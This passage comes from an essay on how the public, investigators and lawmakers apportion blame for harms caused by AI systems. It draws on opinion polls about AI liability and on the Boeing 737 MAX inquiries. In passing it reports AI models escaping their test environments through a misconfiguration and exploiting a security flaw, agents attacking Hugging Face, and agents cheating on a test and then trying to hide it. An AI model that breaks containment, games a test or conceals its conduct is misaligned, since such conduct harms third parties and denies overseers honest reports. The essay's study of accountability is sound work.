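After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents, beginning in April, in which its models got out of their test environments. The models had internet access because someone had misconfigured the system, and they apparently believed they were still in a test. Blaze Media's *Automated cyberattacks are here* (2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both used a test environment maintained by Irregular, an Israeli startup, and suggests that Irregular might be partly to blame.

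This explanation is convenient for Anthropic because it makes the company's models seem mistaken rather than misaligned. Blaze Media, a partisan American outlet, had less at stake in whether the developer or its contractor was at fault. But the configuration may not be the whole explanation. The House Democrats' letter attributes another incident at Irregular, involving OpenAI's models, to both a misconfiguration and the model's ability to exploit a security flaw. If the outcome needed both, naming the contractor doesn't show that the model played a minor part.

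The double-prevention experiments suggest that people would see a tester who left a connection open as more of a cause if such tests were normally well isolated. They don't show whether people would then blame the developer less. A company that hires a contractor to contain its models still chooses the contractor, and people might also expect it to check the contractor's work.

### What the polls ask

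Opinion polls from this period are more about trust in AI companies than about blame. The closest question to blame is in Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for a group that campaigns for stricter rules. Respondents chose which of two statements about "liability protections for AI companies" came closer to their own opinion.

Given two statements, 59% of respondents chose the one saying that people harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" from AI should be able to hold its developers or deployers liable for damages. Another 20% chose the one saying that Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon." The remaining 21% were unsure.

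The two statements describe different harms. Somebody who thinks a company shouldn't have to pay whenever its chatbot gives bad advice might still oppose shielding it from liability after its system helped build a weapon. The weapon example probably led some people to support liability. The first statement also combines developers with deployers, so its 59% doesn't show how many people would blame the company that built the system, and respondents had no option to blame the AI.

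A reader poll on the technology site HackerNoon, *When an AI System Makes a Harmful Error*, also did not list the AI as an answer when it asked who should be held "MOST accountable". Of 258 votes, 33% went to the company that developed and sold the AI, 21% to whoever used it, 11% to the government and 10% to the engineers who wrote the code. Another 16% went to the answer that accountability can't be assigned to a single group. The remaining 9% went to "other", the only option for anyone who wanted to name the AI. The voters were self-selected readers, so the percentages are almost no evidence of what the general public thinks.

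Leaving the AI off the list of options could greatly affect a poll's results. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors assigned fault to the AI when it was listed, and a poll that omits it will count such people as blaming someone else. But listing the AI might also encourage people to blame it when they wouldn't otherwise have thought to. A pollster could measure the effect of listing the AI by including it for a randomly chosen half of respondents and omitting it for the rest.

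None of these polls asked who was to blame for a particular incident. The poll closest in time to one was a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% of the 1,277 American adults polled worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The same share said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% said the opposite.

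This suggests that a developer would have trouble persuading most Americans that it had to hurry because of China. But the question was about what the country should do, not how to judge a company that had already rushed. Someone who prefers safety to speed could still have some sympathy for a company that feared its rivals.

People may also doubt a developer's motives when it asks for stricter rules. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* asked 1,690 American adults about regulations that the AI industry had proposed. About 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% weren't sure. If opinions are similar after a disaster, people may give a developer little credit for its earlier calls to slow down.

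### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor led automated software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control. Boeing had developed the plane in a hurry to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Official investigators have therefore already had to explain a disaster in which a company under competitive pressure sold a product with a flawed automated system.

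The US House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, listed production pressures, including competition with Airbus, among five main themes. The committee used competition to explain Boeing's bad decisions, but not to excuse them. For example, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots turned out to need simulator training for the MAX. That gave Boeing a reason to play down anything new that pilots might have to learn about, including MCAS. The committee did not blame Airbus for making a competitive plane.

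The committee considered the software badly designed because it could act on the reading of one sensor. It mentioned the pilots mainly when discussing Boeing's assumption that they would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The committee therefore treated the pilots' difficulties as a reason to blame Boeing, much as the court treated the boy's ignorance as a reason to blame the gunpowder sellers when it first heard his case.

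The committee also blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, which had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but let it keep flying. The FAA therefore had a specific warning, unlike an inspector who never looked at a developer's tests. The committee still blamed Boeing heavily, despite the FAA's failure.

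Accident investigators chose different causes. In 2019, the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the first crash, including reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, missing information in the manuals, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency. They did not list competition with Airbus. In 2022, the Ethiopian investigators concluded that the most probable cause of the second crash was the MCAS software acting on faulty sensor data. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that the software had contributed, but thought the report should also have said that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

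These differences match the investigators' jobs and sometimes their interests. Accident investigators recommend ways to prevent the next crash, which can include a second sensor but not an end to commercial rivalry. Congress can change how the government certifies planes, and did so a few months after the House report. This fits Harding and colleagues' proposal that the best cause to name depends on what the listener can do about it. But the Ethiopian and American investigators also each emphasised a cause that was less embarrassing for their own country. The Ethiopian state owned the airline, and the American investigators represented the country that had built the plane.

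The House report was not neutral either. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it. But Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican and a pilot, had said at a 2019 hearing that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the emergency. Congress had also encouraged the FAA to delegate more of its work, so the committee was partly judging the results of a policy Congress had supported.

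The MAX inquiries suggest that officials would use a race to explain a developer's mistakes, but not to excuse them. They are less informative about the blame an AI might receive, because MCAS did what its designers had programmed it to do with a bad sensor reading, and nobody had reason to think it had goals of its own. A misaligned AI that noticed a rule and decided to break it would be a much more plausible target for blame.

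### Do officials judge causes differently?

Apparently no experiment has tested whether policymakers show abnormal inflation or causal superseding. Their public statements are a poor substitute, because a senator who calls a company reckless may also be trying to win support for a bill, and might answer differently on an anonymous questionnaire.

In *How Do Politicians Attribute Bureaucratic Responsibility for Performance?* (2017), Poul Nielsen and Donald Moynihan gave Danish local politicians information about schools' results and asked how responsible the principals were for them. The information led the politicians to hold principals more responsible only when the results were poor. This finding is closely related to blame, but the experiment did not vary whether a principal had broken a norm or whether the outcome had needed another cause.

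In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues compared politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens on several decision-making tasks. The politicians were at least as prone as the citizens to some common biases, such as persisting with a failing course of action. Experience in office therefore doesn't seem to protect people from errors of judgment in general, and there is no particular reason to expect it to stop norms from affecting their causal judgments.

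Officials usually learn more about an incident than the public does, because they can demand internal documents, question engineers and hear from competing experts. Learning from data rather than a story may weaken the effect of norms. But the senators at the hearing on Hugging Face also heard a story about agents that cheated on a test and tried to hide it, and most of the documents they could demand would concern what the company had done wrong.
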